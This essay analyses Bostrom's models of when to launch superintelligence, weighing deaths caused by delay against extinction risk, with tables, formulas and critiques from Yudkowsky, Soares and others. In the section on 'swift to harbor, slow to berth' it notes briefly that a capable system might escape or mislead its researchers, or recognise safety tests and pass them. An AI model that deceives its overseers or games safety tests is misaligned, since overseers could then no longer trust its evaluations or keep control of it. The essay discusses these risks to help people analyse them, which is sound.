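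A reader who commented on Bostrom's paper calculated that if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. The example is deliberately extreme, and drugs usually become cheaper once their patents expire. Aligned superintelligence might also make the world so rich that price hardly mattered. Bostrom expects great abundance, but his paper doesn't cover which countries and people would benefit most. A treatment saves only the people who get it, so the number of deaths caused by delay depends on who would have access.

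### Other routes to a longer life

The claim that nothing else would arrive in time is the weakest of the three. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to his book with Soares, Yudkowsky replies to people who say that a delay would cause deaths. He writes that it would, except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people". He and Soares call the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it a false one.

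They suggest three alternatives for people who are ill or old today. Biomedical research can continue without superintelligence, and most of the potential of gene therapy and cancer vaccines is still unrealized. AI built for narrow medical purposes can speed up the research. People who would otherwise die too soon can have their brains preserved until medicine can revive them. They give the same advice to anyone willing to risk everybody's life for a chance at personal immortality, an attitude they call "mustache-twirling villainy".

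These alternatives have more time to work than talk of daily deaths suggests. Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy at about 40 years. A treatment for ageing that arrived in 2050 would come too late for most people who are now eighty but in time for most who are thirty. Someone who thinks ordinary research will probably produce such a treatment by then has much less reason to rush the development of advanced AI.

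Bostrom agrees that the prospect of slower aging would matter a great deal. Suppose people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then mean about five years at the present risk of death and 45 at a tenth of it, which adds up to about the same risk as waiting nine and a half years today. Even before the treatment arrived, people would have more years of life to lose, because they could expect to receive it. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

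Several readers complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough in life extension is without advanced AI. One pointed out that he models eight scenarios for safety progress and several discount rates, but treats other ways of extending life as a side case. Bostrom could fairly answer that he does model that case. But he would presumably recommend more patience if he gave a breakthrough in the next thirty years a 40% chance than if he gave it 2%, and readers cannot tell which is closer to his view.

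In the discussion, Bostrom welcomed progress in longevity medicine as a reason to take longer over superintelligence, but said that technical progress had been slow and that expensive treatments were unlikely to reach enough people to affect the global death rate. AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which he saw as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible, when the available systems would be most useful.

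He added that better medicine would not remove the danger of a big nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which could kill a great many existing people while they waited, even if humanity later recovered. He thought the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI if people somehow became safe both individually and collectively.

Narrow medical AI would be an attractive compromise if it were clear what counts as narrow. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins does only that. But a system that could run a whole research programme on ageing would have to read the literature, form hypotheses, plan experiments and detect its own mistakes, so it could also do much of what AI researchers do. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to avoid anything that brings superintelligence even slightly closer, including research into better algorithms. A ban that strict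 would probably slow medical AI as well, so they may have to accept either a looser ban or slower medical progress.

Brain preservation aims to fix the structure of a person's brain in place soon after their heart stops, in the hope that later technology can restore them. It endangers nobody else. When researchers who favour the practice surveyed neuroscientists, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories. Doctors typically gave a 25% chance that a patient preserved this way could ever be revived. These are guesses about something nobody has done. Still, one of Bostrom's readers pointed out that anybody who would accept a high risk of death for a chance at centuries of life ought to find preservation an attractive option.

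Bostrom thinks there is at least a somewhat decent chance that brain preservation already works and has for decades. Hardly anyone signs up, though, and being frozen means leaving one's family and friends for an unknown period, which many people find unappealing. He is right that preservation will not reduce the death rate much while so few people want it. But low demand does not show that it would fail the people who chose it, and campaigning for it would not require a new scientific discovery.

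### The length of a delay and its death toll

Proposed delays vary widely in length. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Amodei wrote of an "extra year or two" in his September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". A 2025 statement, also organized by the institute, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no end date. Bostrom notes that they suggest using the time to create a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition, and creating that team would presumably take a long time.

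The same slogan about lost lives therefore refers to very different death tolls. About 31 million people die in six months and 124 million in two years, but only some of them would be victims of a delay. Similarly, if a bridge closes for two years, the closure is to blame only for the drownings of people who would otherwise have used the bridge.

The table shows the same calculation for a two-year delay. The calculation assumes that superintelligence would be aligned and that the delay would postpone its medical benefits by exactly two years. Bostrom uses the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the world after a successful launch. At that rate, about six million of the world's eight billion people would still die each year.

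| What superintelligence would have achieved | Calculation | Deaths due to the delay |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths at all | 62 million × 2 | 124 million |
| The death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for everyone | (62 million − 6 million) × 2 | 112 million |
| Half the present death rate | 31 million × 2 | 62 million |
| Half the present death rate, but only for people who suffer half of all deaths | 15.5 million × 2 | 31 million |
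| Nothing that other medicine would not have achieved anyway | 0 × 2 | 0 |

Even the fourth row shows more deaths than most wars have caused, so a supporter of a two-year pause cannot dismiss these deaths just because the usual figure is too high. Anyone who gives aligned superintelligence a 60% chance should multiply each figure by 0.6, and then consider the other 40% of cases, where delay might keep people alive for longer.

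A delay in building superintelligence may not harm the people who die during it. Suppose that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and its cures would take eight years to reach patients. Someone who dies in 2031 would die with or without a two-year delay. The delay would harm people who die in 2038 or 2039, because the cures would not reach patients until 2040. Slow trials and a slow roll-out therefore shift the deaths caused by a delay to people who may feel well today, but do not eliminate them.

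A two-year pause in training more powerful AI might delay cures by less than two years. Scientists could keep using the systems they already had, and health services could use the time to expand laboratories and clinical trials. If clinical trials, rather than a shortage of ideas, were the main obstacle, this preparation might recover much of the lost time.

Barnett's figure for a longer delay is too high. He wrote that delaying major medical discoveries by a decade could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people. At the present rate, about 620 million people die of all causes in ten years. That number will rise as the population ages, but not to a billion in the next decade, and even perfect medicine would not save everyone. If superintelligence would have prevented most deaths, a ten-year delay would still mean several hundred million deaths that could have been prevented.

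At the present rate, about 1.2 billion people would die during a twenty-year delay, equal to roughly 15% of the people now alive. Most existing people would survive it, which weakens the inference from "everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence" to "somebody should build it quickly". A thirty-year-old might want superintelligence eventually but have no great need of it soon, while even a two-year wait would be a serious risk for someone aged eighty-five.

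Amodei takes seriously the deaths that a delay could cause, but he still asks for more time. If he is right that AI could cure most disease within a decade, the extra year or two he wants might lead to tens of millions of deaths that AI could have prevented. He presumably thinks that the danger of AI justifies the delay, or that the delay would not hold up the cures.

### How a pause could go wrong

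Even a delay that goes to plan would lead to these deaths, and Bostrom lists many ways a delay could go wrong. A pause that came too early could seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept a later one, and people who warned of disaster could lose credibility if none followed. Badly written rules could add paperwork without improving safety. Development could move to secret projects, less scrupulous countries or the military, and governments that had signed a treaty could cheat or accuse one another of cheating. The campaign for a pause could intensify international competition, radicalize some of its supporters or provoke AI companies into sidelining their safety researchers. A pause could cause a recession, leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might have reduced, or require a totalitarian system of enforcement. It could also become permanent, or, if computers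 and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could leap ahead when it ended.

One reader objected that most of the items on Bostrom's list describe a failed pause and are not objections to a successful one. The reader argued that a successful pause would also cover better chips and algorithms, and that controlling large data centres need be no harder than controlling nuclear material. This is a fair reply to Bostrom's point about sudden leaps, but it does not help someone who has to vote on a particular bill without knowing whether it will succeed. Bostrom says that his list does not settle any policy, and that calls for a pause could do some good even if they failed, for example by attracting money for safety research.

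Barnett expects the worst part of a pause to be the controls, which he thinks would require coercion and surveillance far more burdensome than those used to control nuclear weapons, especially as AI becomes part of the ordinary economy. He also denies that extra time would automatically make AI better, since developers might use the time to entrench their own interests or existing prejudices. These objections apply much more strongly to an indefinite worldwide ban than to one company's three-month delay of a release.

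Bostrom draws a similar distinction. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. It would also be short, since the leaders are only a few months apart. The United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. A government moratorium could last longer than it should. A strictly enforced worldwide prohibition carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

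Yudkowsky and Soares say they want humanity to take its time, but Bostrom fears that a pause would never end. He compares the problem to that of a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding to do it in another minute. The people in charge of a pause might likewise find a good reason to extend it each time it was due to end. Even if each of them was consistent, the decision might always fall to a generation young and healthy enough to wait a few more decades, while the people who had agreed to the original delay grew old.

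## Comparing the risks for people now alive

People will die while waiting for superintelligence, but waiting may also make its deployment less likely to kill the survivors. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to work out how long a wait would be best for people now alive. He treats deployment as a single event, though he accepts that it may be more gradual.

Bostrom published the paper as version 1.0 and promised a revision, but the forum copy still had that number in August 2026. It differs slightly from the copy on his website, which is also numbered 1.0. On his website, Bostrom calls it "clear" that people will live longer on average if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but on the forum he calls this only "plausible". He also asks forum readers not to fixate on the exact numbers, because he means the models to illustrate general patterns.

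### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom compares the choice of whether to build superintelligence to the choice facing a patient with severe heart disease who could have a risky operation. Without the operation, she can expect to live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation might kill her, but if it succeeds she will have many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which some writers have used, because anyone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe.

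In his simplest model, humanity must launch superintelligence now or never. His figure of 40 years for average remaining life without it is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, everyone would have a healthy 20-year-old's death rate, about 0.07% a year, and so live for 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

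(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, people would live another 140 years on average, although nine times out of ten they would all die at once.

The threshold is this high because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40, and Bostrom says he picked the 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. If AI added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved untreatable, people would have 60 years instead of 40, and the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. A better life after the launch would raise the threshold. If each year were twice as good as a year now, the 33% threshold would become 67%, and the 97% threshold nearly 99%.

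If AI would give people 1,400 years of life, the threshold hardly depends on age. It is 99.6% for someone with five years left and 95% for someone with seventy. If AI adds only 20 years, the same two people have thresholds of 80% and 22%, and they could reasonably vote for opposite policies.

Bostrom denies that a 97% risk is therefore acceptable. He told a reader that saying so could be highly misleading, because the model shows only that launching at a lower risk would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions. The model doesn't account for who would get the benefits, or whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fortieth. The reader's mistake was understandable, because Bostrom headed the table of thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk" and wrote in his abstract that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting".

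The model also assumes that a failed launch kills everyone at once. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that P(doom) could instead be the expected share of people who die, so that a 50% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to a certainty of killing half. He adds that people might tolerate even a 100% chance of misaligned superintelligence, since it might not kill everybody. But the calculation holds only if the survivors live for 1,400 years, and an AI that had seized power might not give them any medicine.

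One of his readers feared that AI could leave many people in inescapable servitude, which might be worse than death. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after a success would be good, the threshold would fall from 97% to 49%.

### The best date to launch

A patient who can safely wait a year for a better surgeon has a better option than surgery today or never. Delaying advanced AI could similarly make its launch safer, so Bostrom assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances and asks which launch date would give people the highest life expectancy.

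He assumes that everyone has the same constant mortality hazard, or yearly chance of dying. When a hazard is constant, life expectancy is one divided by it. The hazard before the launch is therefore m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and the hazard after a successful launch is m₁ = 1/1,400. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. (If it falls by 10% a year, r is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.)

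Someone who waits t years has a chance of e^(−m₀t) of surviving until the launch, which by then carries a risk of p₀e^(−rt). Her life expectancy is the years she can expect before the launch plus the years she can expect after it:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The best date is the one at which a little more waiting stops being worthwhile. Suppose the risk is now p. For each year of waiting, she has a chance m₀ of dying and missing the launch, which would have given her (1 − p)/m₁ years on average. In return, she lives through the year itself, and the risk falls by rp, which is worth rp/m₁ years to her. (This is exact only for very short waits, but the best date depends only on those.) She gains by waiting as long as

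1 + rp/m₁ > m₀(1 − p)/m₁.

Multiplying both sides by m₁ and collecting the terms in p turns this into

p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The rule is therefore to wait while the risk is above (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r) and launch once it falls to that level. Because the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), the best date is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the formula gives a negative number, the risk is already low enough and the best date is today.

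If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, it reaches the threshold of 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%, after 9.4 years.

| Wait | Chance of living to see the launch | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 50% | 700 years |
| 5 years | 88% | 30% | 62% | 875 years |
| 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 64% | 910 years |
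| 15 years | 69% | 10% | 62% | 876 years |
| 20 years | 61% | 6% | 57% | 813 years |
| 40 years | 37% | 0.7% | 37% | 537 years |

Although a 50% risk is well below the 97% threshold, launching today would give people 210 fewer years of life expectancy than waiting for the best date. By that date, a fifth of the people now alive would have died, and the launch would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of killing the rest.

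Launching after five years and launching after fifteen give almost the same life expectancy, about 4% below the maximum. But the earlier launch is three times as likely to kill everyone. Anyone with even a slight reason to care about extinction beyond their own death would choose the later date.

The heart patient analogy is a better guide to whether to launch advanced AI than to when. If she has six months to live and a successful operation would give her seventeen and a half years, she stands to live 35 times as long, the same ratio as 1,400 years to 40. She too should therefore choose the operation now over never having it if the risk is below 97%. But she is far more likely to die while waiting than someone with 40 years left. If the operation's risk fell by 10% a year, she should have it immediately at any risk below 92%, whereas people with 40 years left should wait to launch AI until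 the risk had fallen to 19%.

### Fast and slow safety progress

The best wait is shorter when safety progress is very slow or very fast than when it is moderate. The table gives the threshold for each rate of progress and the best wait from three starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is at most | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
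| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

If the risk falls by 0.1% a year, a decade of waiting reduces a 50% risk only to 49.5%, while more than a fifth of people die. People now alive gain almost nothing from waiting, so they have little reason to delay launch. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it drops from 50% to 5% in the first year and to 0.5% in the second, so a third year of waiting would reduce it little further. The best wait is longest at rates between these two, but with a starting risk of 50% it is under ten years at any rate of progress.

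Bostrom's published table lists the wait from 95% at 1% progress as 14.3 years, but the correct figure is 31.4. A reader who had rebuilt the model in code noticed the mistake, and the formula confirms the reader's figure. The correct wait from 80% is 14.3 years, so he probably entered that number twice. The error doesn't affect his general conclusions, but it understates one of the longest waits in the table.

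### How the assumptions change the wait

The constant hazard of 2.5% a year is a more serious problem. It gives the right life expectancy, but it puts too many deaths in the early years. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, a third of the rate in the model. Most people now alive will die decades from now, when they are old, but under a constant hazard many of them would die young.

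The best launch date depends on how likely people are to die around the time of the launch, not on how long they would live without AI. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they grow older. If it were 1% around the launch date, the threshold in the worked case would fall from 19% to 8%, and the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to about 17. So the basic model sets the launch too early, even by its own standard of counting only existing people.

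The 1,400-year figure matters much less here than in the choice between now and never. If people could live for ever after a successful launch, the 19% threshold would barely change. Only much smaller benefits would make a big difference. If AI added just 20 years to people's lives, they would do best to wait 19.5 years, until the risk was about 6%.

These calculations give a distant year of life as much weight as the next one. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3% a year, at which a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year today. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 present years, and the 40 years about 18. A launch therefore offers less than twice as much life, down from 35 times as much, and the threshold for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 44%.

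Discounting also lengthens most of the waits, since the discount rate joins m₀ and r in the denominator of the rule.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait without discounting | Best wait at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | None | Never launch |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
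| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |

Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. This is true when safety research goes reasonably well, but if it goes badly, an ordinary 3% rate can turn an immediate launch into a wait of decades. Few people now alive would live to see the end of a 76-year wait.

If life would also be better after the launch, the wait becomes shorter again. At a 3% discount rate and 10% progress, the best wait starting from a 50% risk falls from 11.3 years to 6.7 if life becomes twice as good, and to 4.1 if it becomes ten times as good. Discounting can then favour an earlier launch, because impatient people dislike putting off the better life. But however good life would be, people in this case should wait until the risk falls to 34%, because they can enjoy that life only if they survive the launch. The waits are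 somewhat longer if people value each extra year less the more years they already expect to have.

All these dates are averages over people whose preferred dates would differ widely. In the worked case without discounting, the best launch date for an 85-year-old with a one-in-ten chance of dying each year would be within a few months, while for a healthy 30-year-old in a rich country it would be more than twenty years away. Bostrom says poor and miserable people also have more reason to want an early launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain.

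Many policymakers give extra weight to the worst off, a principle known as prioritarianism, and Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch. He says some old people would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but young people also love their parents and grandparents, so the two effects may roughly cancel out.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The basic model assumes that people could launch superintelligence today if they wished and that safety research makes steady progress. Neither assumption is realistic, so Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until a system is ready to deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause before deploying it. He recommends hurrying through the first phase and taking care in the second, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

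He expects safety research to be most productive at the beginning of the pause. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have the finished system, they can run it under restrictions, look for ways it might fail, adjust it and use its own abilities to speed up their work. They will try the most promising ideas first, so progress will eventually slow.

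In his illustration, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, then by 25% over the next year. It falls by 5 or 10% a year for the following five years and by 2% a year after that. He also applies the 3% discount rate and assumes that life is twice as good after the launch and that people mildly prefer to avoid gambles with their lifespans.

Suppose the system will be ready in five years, a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and researchers can reduce that risk by 5% a year until then.

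| Stage | Risk if launched then |
|---|---|
| Today, if a launch were possible | 50% |
| The system is ready | 39% |
| After 0.3 years of pause | 27% |
| After 1.3 years of pause | 20% |
| After 6.3 years of pause | 16% |

In Bostrom's model, the best choice is to launch after a pause of 1.3 years, because another five years would reduce the risk by only four more percentage points. He tries eight scenarios, in which the system is ready now or in five, ten or twenty years. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause lasts between about four months and four years. Even at 99%, it never exceeds 6.3 years.

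The advice to be swift comes from a further version of the model, in which people can also bring forward the date when the system is ready. Suppose it is due in ten years, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year in the meantime. If people could have the system today instead, the best choice in the model is to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. On the original schedule, they would launch ten years later at a risk of 16%. By taking the system today, they would accept ten extra percentage points of risk to avoid ten years of ordinary deaths and start the better life sooner.

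This reasoning depends heavily on the burst of progress at the start of the pause. Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect one, but the 70% and 25% figures are only illustrative. If researchers could make the same progress before the system was ready, people would have no safety reason to hurry towards the pause.

Bostrom also assumes that the finished system cannot kill everyone before launch. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this, because they think the first system strong enough to defeat humanity is dangerous as soon as it exists. A system with superhuman abilities might use them to escape or to mislead the researchers studying it. Bostrom considers a more dangerous pause, in which the ordinary death rate doubles, and finds that the best pause becomes slightly shorter. But a doubled death rate would not kill everyone at once. If the finished system might do so, people would want to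 complete more of the safety work before building it.

Companies are also already following the first half of the slogan, to hurry, and would need more persuading to follow the second, to pause. A company with a lead of a few months could not pause for 1.3 years and stay ahead unless its rivals paused too. A government that sped up development in the hope of a careful pause might get faster development without the pause.

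Bostrom also lets researchers test the system during the pause. At first, they think its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%, which averages 50%. They run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk. If they ran a test before doing any safety work, a pass would lower their average estimate to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. They should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

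If the system is due in five years and progress until then is 5%, Bostrom finds that testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years because good results let people launch sooner. A policy that responds to evidence is better than a date fixed in advance, provided the evidence is reliable. But a misaligned system capable enough to be dangerous might also be capable enough to recognize a test and pass it.

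### Whether the launch would ever come

One reader objected that someone who followed the model would never launch anything. Suppose the model gives a best waiting time of three years. A year later, some people have died and others have been born, so average remaining life expectancy is still 40 years. The reader argued that running the model again would then give another three years, and so on.

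In the basic model, this is wrong, because the risk has changed even if life expectancy has not. In the worked case, the best wait is 9.4 years when the risk starts at 50%. After a year of safety research, the risk is 45% and the best wait is 8.4 years. The 19% threshold depends only on the two hazards and the rate of progress, so it stays fixed while the risk falls towards it. With no progress, the risk would never change, but then the best choice in the model would be to launch at once or never, rather than to wait temporarily.

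The threshold can move if circumstances change. If safety research began cutting the risk by 50% a year instead of 10% just as the risk reached 19%, the threshold would drop to 3.4%. People would then do best to wait about two and a half more years, because each extra year would make the launch much safer.

However, the objection succeeds against a more elaborate version, in which Bostrom assumes that people value extra years less the more they have. With a 50% risk that falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait in this version is 1.9 years, although the risk is still 49.9% by then. People wait because the gamble could kill them at once, and they want a couple more years of life before they take it. If they then ran the model again without counting the years they had just enjoyed, the best wait would again be about 1.9 years. They could avoid this repeated delay by sticking to their original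 plan, but the people in charge of a real launch might not.

Bostrom's swimmer, who keeps putting off getting into cold water, is inconsistent in a similar way, because people often discount the next few moments far more steeply than the distant future. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain the swimmer's delay, and nobody uses a rate that high when planning a holiday or a pension.

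His other worry is that the decision could be left permanently to young and healthy people. In the basic model, this would usually cause a long delay but not an endless one. If the people in charge always had a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying each year, and the risk from launching fell from 50% by 10% a year, they would launch when it reached about 0.3%, after roughly 50 years. The delay would be endless only if they were always as safe as a successful launch would make them, as a committee made up permanently of healthy 20-year-olds would be. The threshold would then be zero, and the committee could wait for ever without acting against its own interests.

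Bostrom thinks competition between companies or countries would probably prevent endless delay. He worries more that a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad control over when advanced AI is launched, might keep putting it off.

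## How much risk a much longer life is worth

Bostrom's 97% threshold for launching superintelligence now rather than never assumes that 1,400 years of life are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. Few people know what their nine-hundredth year would be worth to them, so it helps to leave the number open. Say that the long life is worth B times as much as the ordinary one, and that dying at once is worth nothing. A launch that kills everyone with probability x is then a good gamble if (1 − x) × B is more than 1, so the highest risk worth taking is

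1 − 1/B.

If B is 35, the highest acceptable risk is 97%. Someone who thinks the long life is twice as good as the ordinary one should accept a risk of up to 50%, and someone who thinks it is only a tenth better should accept up to 9%.

B covers the quality of the years as well as their number. One reader of Bostrom's paper observed that most people don't make extreme longevity a priority and often regard the wish for it as a neurosis of the super-rich, and asked how the gamble would look if extra years counted for almost nothing. If life after the launch were twice as good but people placed no value on its extra length, B would be 2 and the threshold 50%. Another reader thought that many religious and conservative people would find such a change in human life repellent. Their B could be below 1, so even a perfectly safe launch would make them worse off.

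### When each extra year is worth less

Ten more years probably mean more to someone who would otherwise live another 30 than to someone who would otherwise live another 1,390. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and that a $10,000 bonus might not persuade them.

He models this with a formula that economists call constant relative risk aversion. It gives x years of life a value of

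x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

where γ, the curvature, sets how quickly extra years lose value. At a curvature of zero, every year counts the same. "Relative" means that only proportions matter: someone who would risk a 10% chance of death to go from 20 years to 40 would also risk it to go from 40 to 80. The long life is therefore worth 35^(1 − γ) times the ordinary one.

Bostrom's middle value for the curvature is 0.26, which lowers B from 35 to about 14 and the threshold from 97% to 93%. This calculation leaves out discounting, treats the years before and after the launch as equally good, and assumes that people know how long each life would last. His low and high values, 0.15 and 0.35, give thresholds of 95% and 90%. Curvature makes more difference to someone who also discounts the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, it lowers the threshold from 44% to 35%.

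At a curvature of 1 or more, having no years left is infinitely bad, so no reward could justify any chance of immediate death. That can't be right about actual people, who accept small risks of death for small rewards, such as when they cross a busy road to buy a newspaper. The problem is that the formula counts only future years, and a person who dies now has none. If it counted from birth, a 30-year-old would have a total of 30 years if they died today, 70 with a normal lifespan, and 1,430 after a successful launch.

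| Curvature | Value of 1,400 years, in ordinary lives | Highest risk worth taking, counting only years ahead | The same for a 30-year-old, counting from birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.26 | 14 | 93% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 51% | 84% |
| 1 | Undefined | None | 78% |
| 2 | Undefined | None | 42% |

Counting years of life from birth means the 30-year-old should accept more risk, because she has already lived a fair number of years. The effect is much smaller for a child. At a curvature of 2, a six-year-old who would ordinarily live to 70 should accept a risk of no more than 8%.

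### From decades to centuries

Bostrom takes his curvature from health economics, where studies usually find that the value of a span of life rises with its length to the power of 0.65 to 0.85. This corresponds to a curvature of 0.15 to 0.35. The studies he cites include Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005), which fitted several curves to people's preferences about length of life in different states of health, and Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2006), which found that a power curve predicted such preferences best.

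These values seem low given his coin example. At a curvature of 0.26, someone with 40 years left should accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death to have 80. Many people who would refuse the coin flip would presumably refuse this too. They may be thinking of children who depend on them, or imagining that they would spend the extra 40 years in a nursing home, and neither reason is good evidence about their curvature. But someone who would accept at most a 10% risk to double their remaining years, all in good health, has a curvature of about 0.85.

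According to the formula, even this cautious person should accept a 42% risk of death to live 1,400 years instead of 40. That increase is slightly more than five doublings, and each doubling makes the life 11% more valuable. But applying the formula to five doublings is an extrapolation from one, and nobody has ever had to choose between 40 years and 1,400.

Two curves can be similar over ordinary lifespans but differ greatly over centuries. On an exponential curve, the value of a life approaches a ceiling as it gets longer. If an exponential curve has the same relative risk aversion at 40 years as Bostrom's power curve, 1,400 years are worth only 4.4 ordinary lives and would justify a risk of up to 77%. A billion years would hardly raise that limit, but on the power curve they would justify a risk of more than 99.999%.

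Bostrom tries an exponential curve and gets similar launch dates, but he applies it after discounting has reduced the value of even the long life to about 65 present years. He acknowledges that the exponential curve can imply much more caution when the potential gain is larger. The surveys are decent evidence that extra years lose value gradually over a normal lifespan. But they can't show how much the later centuries are worth, and a threshold as high as 93% depends on the value of those centuries.

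### Whether it would still be you

A 40-year-old offered another 800 years might also wonder whether she would still be the same person at the end of them, when she might remember nothing of her present life and share none of her present tastes or convictions. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that how bad a death is for someone depends partly on the good things they lose and partly on how closely they are connected psychologically to the later self who would have enjoyed them. He calls interests weighted by this connection time-relative interests.

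In one of McMahan's cases, a 20-year-old has a disease that will kill them within five years. A treatment would cure it but erase their memories and radically change their personality, after which they would live a long and happy life. Someone who cared only about the number of good years would take the treatment. Many people would hesitate, and some would refuse it.

If ties to one's future self weaken over time, later years count for less, as they would under a discount rate. If the ties weaken by 1% a year, halving about every 70 years, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth as much as 93 years lived as one's present self, and the ordinary 40 years are worth 29. The threshold for acceptable risk then falls to 69%.

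However, a cure that erases someone's memory overnight is a poor model of slow change. Most 80-year-olds have little in common with the six-year-olds they once were, but it was surely good for those six-year-olds that they survived. McMahan accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that a newborn's death is less bad for the baby than a young adult's death is for the adult, because the baby has only slight psychological ties to the person it would become. Readers who reject that conclusion have reason to give fading ties less weight in old age too. Those who accept it have a principled reason to want less risk than Bostrom's basic model allows, even if they care only about themselves.

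### Whether seventy years are enough

Many people feel that a person who dies at 90 has had a full life and a person who dies at 19 has not. Bioethicists who defend the "fair innings" argument conclude that health services should give priority to people who have not yet had a normal lifespan. Bostrom notes that this is a claim about fairness between people. If it became normal to live to 500, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years.

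Bostrom distinguishes it from a view he calls the "full cup", on which life beyond about 70 adds little value for anyone. If those later years were worth nothing, a 30-year-old would have about 40 valuable years left with or without superintelligence. A successful launch could make those years better but not add to them, while a failed launch would take them all away. If success made them twice as good, the highest risk of failure worth taking for her would be 50%. An 80-year-old would have nothing to gain or lose. Bostrom accepts that on this view the best launch date would be significantly later.

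He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with what usually comes with it. Old people today often have several illnesses, have lost many of their friends and expect to get worse, so it would not be surprising if ten more years like that held limited appeal. A 90-year-old with the body of a 20-year-old and all their friends still alive would be in a very different position.

Even people whose old age is hard often value it highly. Bostrom cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The relatives and others who made decisions for them tended to underestimate how unwilling they were to trade time for health. A year later, the surviving patients were even less willing to do so.

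This is good evidence against a cut-off at 70. But the patients were thinking about a single year, and they could want that year very much without wanting another thousand. A life may still become full at some point, but later than defenders of that view think.

### Wealth, longevity and the risk of extinction

Another reason for wanting superintelligence, besides medicine, is that it might make people vastly richer. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, roughly calculated how much risk such growth could justify, and the answer surprised him, according to SIEPR, the university's institute for economic policy research. He developed the calculations into a model, which he published in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

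In Jones's model, a planner decides how many years to use AI. In his main illustration, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. According to notes on a talk he gave at Markus Academy (2023), the planner aims to maximize the chance of survival multiplied by the utility people get from consumption.

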